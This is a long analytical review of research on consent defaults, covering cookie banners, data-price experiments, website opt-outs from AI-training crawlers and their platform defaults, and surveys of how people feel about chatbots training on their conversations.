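Companies don't seem to get consent mainly through manipulation. Even on the neutral banner, 65% of people accepted all cookies on the directed visits and 61% did so in natural browsing. When closing the banner was counted as the choice people believed they were making, intended acceptance was 62% to 63%. Farronato and colleagues also cite two lab studies without manipulative designs in which acceptance was higher, at 77% and 83%.

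When the researchers asked people why they had accepted, the most common reason was trust in the website (38.6%). Another 21.9% mentioned convenience, and 17.6% wanted the site to work properly. Fewer than 4% said they were unsure what cookies do. Trust suggests real approval, or at least a lack of worry. Convenience is harder to interpret, because some of these people may have cared too little to think about the choice and picked the biggest group of cookies to dismiss the banner.

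In a discussion of *Designing Consent*, Jin (2026), an economist at the University of Maryland, asked whether an acceptance rate of 61% to 65% was too high, given how much concern people express about privacy in surveys. Jin also asked whether people accept because they fear that a site will stop working if they refuse. Chatbot users generally don't have that reason to leave training on, because the chatbot works as before when they turn it off. Gemini is an exception, because its setting also controls other features.

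The sample may also have leaned toward acceptance. Everyone in it had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, which people who hate tracking would probably decline to do. The researchers had also told participants that the extension couldn't enforce a refusal on sites without a consent form, which include many American sites. However, Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), a revised version of the study, reports a follow-up survey in which the participants' privacy attitudes were consistent with those of separate American and European samples. The survey can't show whether people in those samples would have clicked the same buttons.

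The overall acceptance rate also doesn't show how choices varied by site and by type of cookie. People were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites than on shopping sites. Of the few who chose particular kinds of cookies in the settings, 83% allowed those for preferences and functionality, and only 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering ads. These people were unusually careful, so the 7% can't be generalized to everyone. But their choices show that a person may welcome one use of their data and refuse another, which they can't express through a single button. A chatbot's training toggle has the same limitation, since it usually covers both recipe requests and questions about medical tests.

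### Is acceptance the best default?

Farronato and colleagues estimated that, among policies that keep a separate banner on every site, people would be best off with a clear banner that defaults to acceptance when someone closes it.

They built a model in which each person gets some value *θ* from accepting cookies and zero from rejecting them. Opening the settings has a cost, *C*. Someone who closes the banner acts on the probability *p* they give to the site accepting cookies as a result, but the site's real default decides what they get. If that default is acceptance, then:

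value that the person expects from the default = *pθ*

value that the person gets = *θ*

error = *θ* − *pθ* = (1 − *p*)*θ*

The model sorts people into three types. "Acceptors" (45%) like accepting cookies, "rejectors" (18%) strongly dislike it, and "discerners" (37%) mildly like it and are more willing to choose particular kinds of cookies. For rejectors, *θ* is −4.96 and *C* is 2.65, so a rejector who closes the banner, wrongly believing that this refuses cookies (*p* = 0), loses almost twice as much as they would have by opening the settings.

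To turn these units into dollars, the researchers assumed that the cost of opening the settings is the value of the time it takes. They used wages estimated from participants' incomes and supposed that people would see a banner on each of about 53 sites a week. Only the differences between rows mean anything, because the zero point is arbitrary:

| Policy (dollars per person per week) | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
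|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Clear banner, closing rejects (EU norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Clear banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Clear banner, closing accepts, and people know it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

The case for acceptance as the default comes down to seven cents a week, the difference between the second and third rows. Acceptors gain 26 cents and discerners gain 35 cents, while rejectors lose $1.03. Weighted by the size of each group:

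0.454 × 0.26 + 0.369 × 0.35 − 0.176 × 1.03 ≈ 0.07

This is a real argument for opt-out designs that doesn't depend on tricking anyone. If most people would say yes, a default of "yes" saves them trouble. Lin's revised version describes the best default as what the majority prefers. But seven cents is a very small margin for a calculation with this many assumptions. If even a modest number of people clicked "accept" because they feared the site would break, or just to get rid of the banner, the better default could easily be rejection. The calculation also adds up dollars regardless of who gains them, so small conveniences for the majority can outweigh a larger loss to a minority.

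(There is a discrepancy in the paper as well. Its description of the model reverses the beliefs about closing the banner, so that 52% think it accepts cookies and 22% think it rejects them. The estimates themselves seem to use the right figures, since rejectors gain the most from learning the truth, but the description leaves some doubt.)

The other differences are much larger than seven cents. Moving from the common American design to either clear banner is worth about 60 cents a week, and a single choice in the browser is worth several dollars because it saves people from dealing with dozens of banners. A single choice would save AI users much less time, since they already make the training choice only once per service. The 60-cent gain is more relevant to them because it comes mostly from letting people refuse without hunting for the button.

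### What a default does to the price of data

Cookie banners show whether people say yes or no, but not how strongly they feel. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024) measured the strength of these preferences by asking 5,028 American Facebook users what they would charge to share their data with researchers and advertisers.

The researchers asked about five kinds of data: profile information, posts, likes, lists of friends and followers, and answers to the survey itself. For each kind, participants saw a list of prices, chose yes or no at each one, and then typed the exact amount they wanted. There was a 2% chance that the researchers would carry out one of a participant's answers. If they did, a computer would draw a price between $0 and $95, and if it was at least as high as the amount requested, the participant would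 hand over the data and receive the drawn price. This rule makes honesty the best strategy, because participants who ask for too much might miss an offer worth taking, and those who ask for too little might sell their data for less than it is worth to them.

The researchers randomly varied the default. Some people saw a list with "yes" already selected at every price (an opt-out default), some saw "no" already selected (opt-in), and some saw nothing selected and had to choose.

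People asked for about 22% less money with the opt-out default than with the opt-in default. Lin and Strulov-Shlain took this percentage directly from a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives about 20%. The 2023 version of their paper gave a range of 14% to 22%, depending on how they treated very high answers. In dollars, the difference was about $5, and the average price was around $54.

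When people had to make an active choice, with no default, the result was roughly halfway between the results under the two defaults. Unlike in the organ donation experiment, neither default matched that result.

The default mattered less than the range of prices people saw. People who saw prices from $0 to $50 asked for about 37% less than people who saw prices from $50 to $100, even though they could type any amount afterward. They also refused to sell at any price more often, 21.2% of the time compared with 15.5% for the higher range. It seems the low prices annoyed some people or tempted them to stop thinking about the exact amount.

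Whatever the design, people still wanted more for their friends lists than for their survey answers, which suggests that their valuations weren't arbitrary. They refused to sell friends lists at any price 31.7% of the time, compared with 7% for survey answers. People who would never sell one kind of data were usually willing to sell another, and only 3.7% refused to sell anything. A design can therefore raise or lower the prices people ask without changing which data they guard most closely.

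A price reduction of one fifth is modest compared with the effects in the pension and savings studies, but participants here had done a practice round and had to type an exact figure for each item, which left little room for inertia. Lin and Strulov-Shlain present the experiment as a demonstration of how design affects who shares data, and warn against applying the exact numbers to other settings.

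### Who ends up sharing

People who asked the lowest prices for their data were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and they clicked on more Facebook ads. People with these characteristics also tended to respond more to the design. An opt-out default with the low price list collected the most data, but it could make the sample less representative because it had the largest effect on people who were already overrepresented.

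Much of this came from the price list, which had the strongest effect on people who valued their data least (a correlation of −0.46). The effect of the default hardly varied with how much people valued their data (−0.04). An AI company's opt-out setting usually comes without a price, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the setting itself would disproportionately draw in poorer or younger users.

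Lin and Strulov-Shlain also simulated what a company would collect under each design. When few people shared, a company could make its data much more representative by collecting slightly less of it. Switching to the least biased design typically reduced bias by nearly 5% for every 1% of data lost. The trade-off between volume and representativeness shrank as more people shared, because a sample that includes almost everyone can't differ much from the population.

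An opt-in design for AI training might produce a smaller and less representative group of users, which is a point in favor of opt-out designs. But a developer can learn only how its users write from a representative sample, not whether they are happy to be in it.

### Three opt-outs outside the lab

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) examines AdChoices, a program that the American advertising industry introduced in 2010. People could click a small icon on an ad to reach a website where they could opt out of ads based on their browsing. People express strong privacy concerns in surveys, but in data from an ad exchange, only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single displays of an ad) went to users who had opted out.

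To opt out, a person had to notice the icon, guess that it led to a setting, click it, and then use a separate website, so the 0.23% opt-out rate does not mean that over 99% of people supported tracking. The opt-out was also easy to lose. AdExchanger's *The State Of Opt-Outs* explains that it relied on cookies, which the privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer called "very fragile". People who regularly cleared their cookies to protect their privacy could delete their opt-out too. The 0.23% also counts ads rather than people, so it depends on how much each person browsed.

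The advertising industry had little financial reason to make opting out easier. According to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*, ads shown to users who had opted out brought publishers 52% less revenue.

Apple took the opposite approach in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Farronato and colleagues cite an industry figure of about 44% consent in 2024, so more than half refused. The contrast with AdChoices suggests that many people will refuse tracking when asked.

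The two settings differed in more than the default. Apple puts the refusal first and uses wording that discourages sharing, and phones may hold more sensitive data, such as location. Lin and Strulov-Shlain note that many apps also show their own screen before Apple's prompt to persuade people to agree. The 44% therefore reflects both Apple's discouragement and the apps' persuasion, so neither it nor the 0.23% is a neutral measure of what people want. People also faced a direct question on the neutral cookie banner, but 61% of them accepted.

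Publicity can raise opt-out rates even when the opt-out form changes little. In spring 2021, England's health service announced that it would collect patients' records from their family doctors for planning and research unless the patients opted out. Doctors and privacy campaigners criticized the plan, the press covered the dispute, and more than a million people opted out of sharing their health data in a single month. A national online opt-out had existed since 2018, so an easier form can't explain the surge. Many of these people had probably never heard of the opt-out before, so their earlier failure to use it was weak evidence of their views.

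Even so, other things changed besides salience. The plan was new, its start date acted as a deadline, and much of the coverage was about private companies getting access to medical records. Some people who opted out may have been reacting more to alarming headlines than to the details. There were also two separate opt-outs, and the online one didn't by itself stop the collection from doctors' surgeries, so the number of people who used it isn't a reliable count of objections to the plan. The episode does show how quickly an opt-out rate can go out of date. If a similar controversy broke out over chatbot conversations, the previous month's rate would be a poor guide to what users thought.

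### A default that made no difference

*Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products* (Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of AI, and it found no effect of the default. In April 2024, the researchers described a hypothetical app called Smart-Scan to 1,734 people in the United States and Europe. The app would read a person's email and help them write better messages.

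The researchers varied whether the app was active from the start or had to be activated, how much people learned about the privacy risks, and whether the servers were in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong. Willingness to use the app was 1.8 points lower when people had to activate it (standard error 2.3 points), a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 3.3 points lower when people received the extra information about risks. That difference was also too small to distinguish from chance, but it became detectable when the researchers applied stricter rules about whom to include.

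People were 8 to 11 points more willing to use the app if the servers were in the EU rather than Hong Kong. Those who worried about AI or wanted strong data protection were less willing to use it. An opt-out toggle offers only yes or no, so a user who would agree only if the data stayed under European law can't say so.

The sample is large enough to rule out an effect anywhere near the 27-point average that wider research on defaults has found for yes-or-no choices. But the experiment was narrower than the other studies. The researchers told people about the app's default and then asked whether they would use it, so nobody could become a user by doing nothing. The result suggests that people didn't take automatic activation as much of a recommendation. It provides very little evidence about friction or procrastination, because the users of an email tool that really did start reading messages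 by default would also include everyone who never got around to switching it off.

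## Who sets the AI training opt-outs found on websites?

Platforms and hosting companies set many of the AI training opt-outs on websites, often without the owner doing anything. Their defaults accounted for 78% of the refusals one researcher found on Czech sites in October 2026. Under these defaults, an owner who does nothing is counted as refusing training, which is the opposite of the usual chatbot default.

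### How a website refuses training

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages automatically, and some collect text for AI training. Before copying anything, a crawler is supposed to read the site's robots.txt, a text file that the site can use to ask particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, to stay away. Since 2025, the file can also contain Content Signals, a format from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. The signal "search=yes, ai-train=no" allows search engines and refuses training. Leaving a signal out expresses no preference under Cloudflare's rules, but EU copyright law generally lets AI developers mine pages they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form.

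For many site owners, a shop platform, hosting company or publishing software writes this file, and some of these providers include an AI training opt-out. They probably lose little by doing so, because their customers are the site owners and, unlike chatbot companies, they don't depend on the sites' content to train their own models.

The file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) cites a finding by the company TollBit that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had told them to avoid.

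### Tracing each refusal

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured how many Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites refuse AI training. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every domain on lists taken from Common Crawl, a public web archive and the main source of web data for training AI models. Of the 3,445,751 sites the crawl reached, 45,837 (1.3%) refused. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia.

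A site counted as refusing if it completely blocked at least one named AI crawler, carried the "ai-train=no" signal, or objected in one of a few rarer ways. This definition is broad because it includes sites that may have objected to only one developer. Depending on the country, 20% to 42% of the sites that named crawlers named only those of a single company.

Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with templates from known platforms and hosts to find out who had set each refusal. Some templates include a refusal by default, while others include one only if the owner switches it on. If a file matched no template but was identical on at least two sites, Lawenda classed it as shared, perhaps from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files.

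Lawenda identified shops on two e-commerce platforms, Shoptet and IdoSell, by parts of the file that don't concern AI, such as shopping cart addresses. If Lawenda had used their AI refusals instead, every shop identified would have been one that refused. Lawenda could identify sites on the German host PixelX only by their refusals, and so left them out of the statistical models.

In a blind check of 300 sites, the classification matched a language model's separate labels on 299, though this is a weaker check than one by human experts. The study overstates how many refusals owners wrote themselves, because 43% of the "individual" files appeared to be computer-generated.

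### What happens when the default is refusal

Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of refusals in Czechia and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Within each platform, the starting position made an enormous difference:

| Platform or service | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites carrying its refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Poland | Refuses | 95.2% |
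| Shoptet, Hungary | Refuses | 67.0% |
| Shoptet, Slovakia | Refuses | 62.4% |
| Shoptet, Czechia | Refuses | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Doesn't refuse | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Doesn't refuse | 0.19% |

Shoptet's default was only weeks old. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show the refusal appearing on 23 of them between early or mid-August and September 2026. Shop owners can set search, AI answers and AI training separately, allowing or disallowing each one or leaving it unset. A trial shop in November started with search allowed, AI answers unset and training disallowed.

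Without this template, the Czech refusal rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%, assuming the shops wouldn't otherwise have refused. Because one company changed a setting, somebody who surveyed Czech websites in July and again in October could have mistakenly reported that opposition to AI training had more than quadrupled.

Shoptet's market share also explains most of the Czech and Slovak gaps with Germany, which could look like differences in national attitudes. In Lawenda's model, Czech sites were 3.24 percentage points more likely to refuse than German ones, but only 0.33 points more likely after accounting for platforms. The Slovak gap fell from 2.36 to 0.38 points. Platforms explained much less of the Polish gap, which fell only from 1.50 to 1.24 points.

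The study is observational, and merchants who choose IdoSell may have different views from people who choose Squarespace. The model's platform labels also come from the same file that contains the refusal, so the study counted a shop that replaced its platform's file as having no platform. This probably exaggerates the platforms' effect.

But differences of opinion are very unlikely to explain why 95% of sites on one platform opt out and 0.2% on another do. The Shoptet change is better evidence than the comparison between platforms because it involves the same shops over a few weeks, although the archive check covered only 25 of them.

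### Delegated consent

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. IdoSell's 95.2% opt-out rate, under a default that refuses AI training, is not evidence of near-unanimous opposition, just as a 5% opt-out rate under a chatbot company's permissive default is not evidence of 95% support. Both majorities consist mostly of people who left a setting alone.

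Merchants who changed the setting are better evidence of what site owners want than those who left it alone. About 5% of IdoSell shops didn't carry the refusal, and about 1% of Shoptet shops explicitly permitted all uses. Both shares are small, as are the shares of Cloudflare and Squarespace sites whose owners switched a refusal on. IdoSell's setting covers AI robots in general, so some merchants may have changed it to appear in a chatbot's answers, whatever they thought about training.

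More than a third of Czech Shoptet shops had no Content Signals line. Some owners may have cleared the setting, but it isn't clear how many did so deliberately, so we can't assume that the owner of every shop without the line rejected the default.

Someone who pays a platform to run the technical side of a shop may be glad to leave the decision about AI training to the platform as well. An opt-out default also protects owners who object to training but would never get around to changing the setting, though it opts out owners who would have allowed training too. Lawenda suggests surveying owners to find out whether they know about the setting.

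Courts also haven't settled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court treated an image agency's refusal as the photographer's own. But the agency was acting under a contract, while a shop owner may never have discussed AI training with the platform. By October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice hadn't decided the appeal.

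### The refusals that Common Crawl misses

Lists of websites taken from Common Crawl miss many sites that opt out of AI training. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so it rarely archives sites that block it.

Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the full public register of Slovak domains and could reach 7,787. Of these, 4.30% refused AI training (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate was 2.94% among sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among sites missing from it. Relying on the list alone would therefore understate the Slovak refusal rate by about a third.

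Blocks on CCBot account for this gap. They appeared on 2.75% of the missing sites and 0.35% of the listed ones, while other refusals were about equally common in both groups.

The missing sites also affect estimates of who set the refusals. Platform defaults accounted for 71% of refusals on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where individual files accounted for 47%. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The Czech figure of 78% probably overstates the role of platforms for the same reason, but only the Slovak register was public, so Lawenda couldn't measure by how much.

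### Popular sites refuse more often

Sites on a list of the world's most popular domains refused AI training 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% refused. Refusal rates among popular websites are therefore a poor guide to rates among ordinary ones.

News publishers opt out even more often. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. It found that 41.3% block CCBot and 38.1% block GPTBot, though 50.9% block none of the AI crawlers it follows.

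Larger publishers may have staff who know about crawlers, but they may also have more to lose if a chatbot can answer from their articles. So the difference in opt-out rates between popular and ordinary sites doesn't show whether small owners would opt out if they had the same help. Lawenda points out that some owners may have decided to stay visible in AI search.

### Creators who want to be asked

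Newton-Rex argues that opt-out rates greatly understate creators' objections. In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI companies must ask copyright holders before using their work, and 93% wanted payment. Polls of authors and artists gave similar results. Yet a Cloudflare analysis from July 2024 found that only 8.8% of the 1,000 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, as did about 3% of the top million.

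Besides creators who never hear about an opt-out, Newton-Rex points to those who put it off or hesitate because they aren't sure what refusing would do. Robots.txt also works only on sites the creator controls. A composer whose music appears on Spotify, SoundCloud and other people's videos can't protect those copies by editing a file on a personal website.

This is a convincing reason not to treat creators' silence as approval, but it doesn't follow that 95% of them would refuse. The poll question was whether companies should need permission, and someone who says yes might still grant it, especially for a fee. Musicians and website owners are also different groups. Many sites belong to shops and small businesses that use them to advertise their goods or services.

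Newton-Rex also cites Cloudflare's finding that 85.2% of customers who took action on AI crawlers blocked them, while 10% allowed them. Cloudflare concluded that its customers didn't want these crawlers. But owners who are happy to let crawlers in have little reason to change the setting if crawlers can already enter. The 85.2% covers only customers who acted, and it probably overstates opposition among everyone else.

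### Cloudflare's higher figures

Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that by September 2026, 17% of sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training and under 1% refused search crawlers. Lawenda found that a far smaller share used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, even though Cloudflare (2025) had already counted more than 3.8 million domains using that file to refuse training.

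One likely reason is that Cloudflare can block a crawler within its own network, and those blocks don't appear in the files Lawenda collected. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has also asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Owners probably refuse more often when asked directly than when blocking is an optional setting. The two sources also cover different sets of sites.

The gap between 17% and 1% suggests that many owners who refuse training still want people to find their sites. Cloudflare's question about AI crawlers may explain some of the gap, since it drew attention to one kind of crawling. But owners also have an obvious reason to treat search crawlers differently, since search engines send them visitors.

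### Owners who want AI to find them

Some owners may want AI companies to use their pages. In *Say it once*, a Cloudflare post from August 2026, Lee suggests that an online store might want everything "crawled and trained on" so that a chatbot recommends its products. Shoptet, however, chose to refuse training by default for its shops. Cloudflare now refuses training by default only for new customers who say they earn money from ads on their pages, and everyone else starts without a block. Both companies are guessing what their customers want, and they have guessed differently for online stores.

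Other owners may object to training but fear losing visitors. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that the main problem for small sites is getting found at all. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a crawler that collects pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks it can lose its place in search results. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

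In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that existing blocks on training would soon apply to these mixed crawlers too. Owners who had already blocked training could have disappeared from Google's results unless they changed their settings in time. In September Cloudflare dropped that plan and introduced a way to refuse training while staying in search (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Rijo notes that this still depends on search companies honoring the request, and that Microsoft doesn't expect to support it until early 2027. If the option works, more owners may refuse training because they can do so without leaving search, even if their views on training haven't changed.

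## What do people say when asked about training on their data?

People mostly say no when asked whether a large company may train AI on their data, but they mostly agree to give a few anonymized chats to a public research project. In a German survey in 2025, 7% of Facebook and Instagram users wanted Meta to train on their data. In a Swiss experiment in 2026, 92% of participants agreed to donate their conversations to an open-source model.

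Unlike an opt-out rate, a survey can capture the views of people who have never opened a settings menu. But people give up nothing by reporting a preference when asked (a "stated preference"), and their answers can change with the wording of the question.

### Meta's users in Germany

Meta began training on the public posts of adult users in Germany on May 27, 2025. Anyone who wanted to keep older posts out had to object by May 26, according to *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU. In June, the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 people in Germany who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. It found that 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, 66% didn't, and 27% didn't care.

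The survey's sponsor, noyb (2025), is a European privacy group that was in a dispute with Meta. It sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May and was considering a class action when it published the results in August. Evidence that users didn't want the training would help its legal case. Meta rejected the accusations and described its plans as "fully compliant" with EU rules, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

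The sponsor's interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it does affect how the headline presents them. In the headline, "only 7%" of users want the training, which leaves out the 27% who didn't care. Somebody on Meta's side could use the same answers to report that a third of users had no objection. The word "want" also excludes anyone who would allow the training without wanting it. Even with the 7% and the 27% counted together, opponents outnumbered them by about two to one.

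In the same survey, about 73% knew of Meta's plans, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, just 21% recalled Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some people will have seen a notice and forgotten it, so these figures probably understate how many people the notices reached. They still suggest that many users learned about the training from somewhere else, such as the news. A company whose plans attracted less publicity would presumably leave more of its users unaware.

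(One of the group's other figures is shaky. It estimates that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard about the change, by applying the German result to 274 million users. But 27% of 274 million is about 74 million, and awareness in Germany may not match awareness in Greece or Ireland.)

Together, the answers on awareness and on training give a minimum for the number of informed opponents. Suppose that every one of the 27% who hadn't heard of the plans was against them. That would still leave:

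66% − 27% = 39%

So at least 39% of these users had heard of the plans and didn't want their data used. If Meta's objection rate in Germany were 10%, at least 29% of users would have known about the plans and disagreed but not objected. Meta hasn't published the rate, and some of these people may have heard about the training but not the objection form. Others may have formed an opinion only when the interviewer asked. But if fewer than 39% of users objected, approval, indifference and not having heard of the plans can't fully explain why the rest didn't.

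### What chatbot users know about the switch

Chatbot users seem to know less than Meta's users did. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, drawn from a representative sample of 3,270. Of the 906, 53.8% didn't know their inputs could help train a model, and another 10.5% didn't believe this happened. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, while 76.5% weren't sure.

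These answers are from June and July 2024, and awareness may have grown since then. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found that 53% of 1,944 American adults surveyed in June 2026 still didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. It also found that 58% were uncomfortable with the practice, including 30% who were very uncomfortable.

DuckDuckGo benefits if people worry about other chat services, because it runs a competing one and advertises it in the same post as the private alternative. Its awareness figure is believable because academic researchers have found something similar. The 58% needs more caution because of what else the survey covered. DuckDuckGo describes it as people's reaction once they learned what happens to their chats, and the survey also quizzed them about subpoenas, lawsuits and employees reading conversations. If those questions came first, they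 could easily have made people more uneasy about training.

Very few surveys ask whether people have used a training opt-out. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked this in a survey of 354 Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person rated four of nine privacy controls, and 14% of those who saw the training opt-out said they had used it. That is probably only about 20 people, their answers are self-reported, and they have an unusual amount to protect. Still, in the absence of company figures, the result is a rare clue to what an opt-out rate might be.

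Participants in this study had trouble understanding what the opt-out did, and they preferred controls that let them delete things. They also often doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. Such distrust is another reason people might keep a default, and the research on pensions and organ donation doesn't cover it. A user who objects to training may know where the switch is but leave it alone because they don't believe the company will honor it, and a simpler menu wouldn't change their mind.

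### Which safeguards make training more acceptable

Survey researchers can also describe a use of data, change one detail at a time, and see whether people's ratings change. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, did this with 300 American ChatGPT users. They relied on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient who describes a symptom to a doctor hasn't agreed to let the doctor tell an employer about it.

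Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organization. The researchers randomly varied the organization, its country, its purpose, the type of conversation, and three safeguards. People then rated how appropriate each use was, from 0 to 100:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 points |
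| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (could be chance) |
| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 |
| Purpose is training future AI models, instead of improving the user experience | −0.4 (could be chance) |

Removing all three safeguards, which included consent and anonymization, lowered the rating by only about 7.5 points out of 100. Even with all three in place, a typical scenario scored about 41, on the disapproving side of the neutral midpoint of 50.

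Other details made no detectable difference. People gave much the same ratings whether the scenario named a hospital or an insurance company, research on AI's risks or personalized advertising, and the United States or China. Tran and colleagues suggest that people see sharing chats as a problem whoever receives them. That may be right, but people may also have skimmed thirty near-identical paragraphs in which only seven details changed, which would make every detail seem to matter less. The scenarios involved sending chats to another organization, so the ratings don't directly measure what people think of OpenAI training on conversations it already holds.

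The same participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history in exchange for more personalized answers. Their average agreement was 63 out of 100, compared with 17 for access to their email.

In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg found more acceptance when they asked about research. They asked 157 Americans whether they would take part in studies that involved talking to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 versions of the study description, and overall they said yes 61% of the time.

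Anonymization had by far the largest effect on their answers. People were also less willing if the researchers would keep the data indefinitely rather than for two months. Willingness was lowest when the researchers would seek no further consent for new uses of the data. Promising to inform people, letting them opt out, or letting them opt in raised it by about the same amount on average.

In both studies, people cared about being told, and the researchers detected little additional effect from a right to decide. This is at most limited support for an opt-out toggle in a settings menu, because the opt-out that Alzughbi and colleagues described came with a notice about each new use. People's judgments of a described arrangement also don't show how they would behave under it. Somebody may think an opt-out is fair because they expect to use it, and then never get around to it.

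An exception was the case most like an ordinary chatbot account, in which the data would include a person's name and email address and would improve the model's accuracy. In that case, people felt more comfortable with an opt-in than with only being informed.

Training itself didn't put people off in this study. They were more willing to take part if their data would tailor the chatbot to their needs than if nobody would train on it, and they thought it more appropriate to use the data to improve accuracy than not to. One participant found it silly to worry about anonymized data. These participants favor training, so we can't assume that everyone who leaves training switched on is unaware of the setting or too worn down to change it. But the scenarios described the benefits of training without mentioning that a model might reproduce what it had learned, and everyone had already signed up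 to a website that pays people to take part in research.

### The Swiss experiment where almost everyone agreed

The best evidence for widespread willingness to share data for training comes from Switzerland. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming national votes, using Apertus, an open-source model from two Swiss universities. Participants asked it at least two questions and then decided whether to donate their anonymized conversation to help train the model.

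Participants had to actively choose whether to donate their chats or decline, and 188 of 205 (91.7%) agreed to donate. The chats were about politics, which Swiss law treats as sensitive. Participants didn't know that the donation was simulated and that nobody would keep their chats.

The researchers had expected the design of the request to matter. Some participants saw a label, modeled on the ones on food, that showed where the model came from and how it protected data. Some saw a control panel where they could limit how the project used their chats, and some saw both:

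| What people saw before deciding | Share who donated |
|---|---|
| Short text only | 90.0% |
| Label | 90.6% |
| Control panel | 93.3% |
| Label and control panel | 93.0% |

None of these differences is larger than chance could produce. Labels and controls could still be useful, though. When 90% of people agree without them, a better design can add at most ten percentage points (a ceiling effect). With about 100 people on each side of a comparison, a rise from 90% to 95% could easily have gone unnoticed. The label also didn't make people feel better informed, so the study couldn't test what better information would do.

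Self-selection is a more serious concern. About half the participants came from LinkedIn, university networks and the researchers' personal contacts, and people tend to help someone they know. But participants from a commercial survey panel donated just as often, at 92.9%. Another 79 people started the study but didn't finish, some of whom may have left because they disliked the request. Even if we count everyone who dropped out or failed the attention check as a refusal, a majority still donated (188 of 291 people, or 65%).

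These people agreed to something quite different from what AI companies do. They shared two or three questions about ballot initiatives, which many of them didn't consider personal, whereas the data AI companies train on can include months of conversations about a user's health or work. The request also came from a non-commercial project with a civic purpose. The reasons people gave most often were improving AI, supporting democracy and helping research. Wildemann and Ambach acknowledge that people may have felt awkward refusing a request framed as support for Swiss democracy.

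Of the 102 people who used the control panel, 73.5% would share the full conversation, but 67.6% allowed only academic research. So at most a third were open to commercial use, in a group where 93% donated. A company couldn't cite the 91.7% as evidence that people would let it train on their chats, because most of those who could rule out commercial use did so.

This also casts some doubt on Tran and colleagues' finding that purpose makes no difference. People may overlook the purpose when it is one of seven details in a paragraph about a hypothetical situation, but still care about it when they have to decide what happens to a conversation they have just had.

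### Meeting the switch in the middle of a chat

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched people encounter the training switch during other tasks. They asked ten computer science students to think aloud while using a simulated ChatGPT to summarize emails, search contracts and draft messages. The students didn't know the study was about privacy.

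In the first session, the switch was in the settings menu, as it is in ChatGPT, and nobody looked for it. In the second session, a few days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing details such as a name or a social security number. The panel offered to disguise the details and included a shortcut to the training switch. This time four of the ten students opted out.

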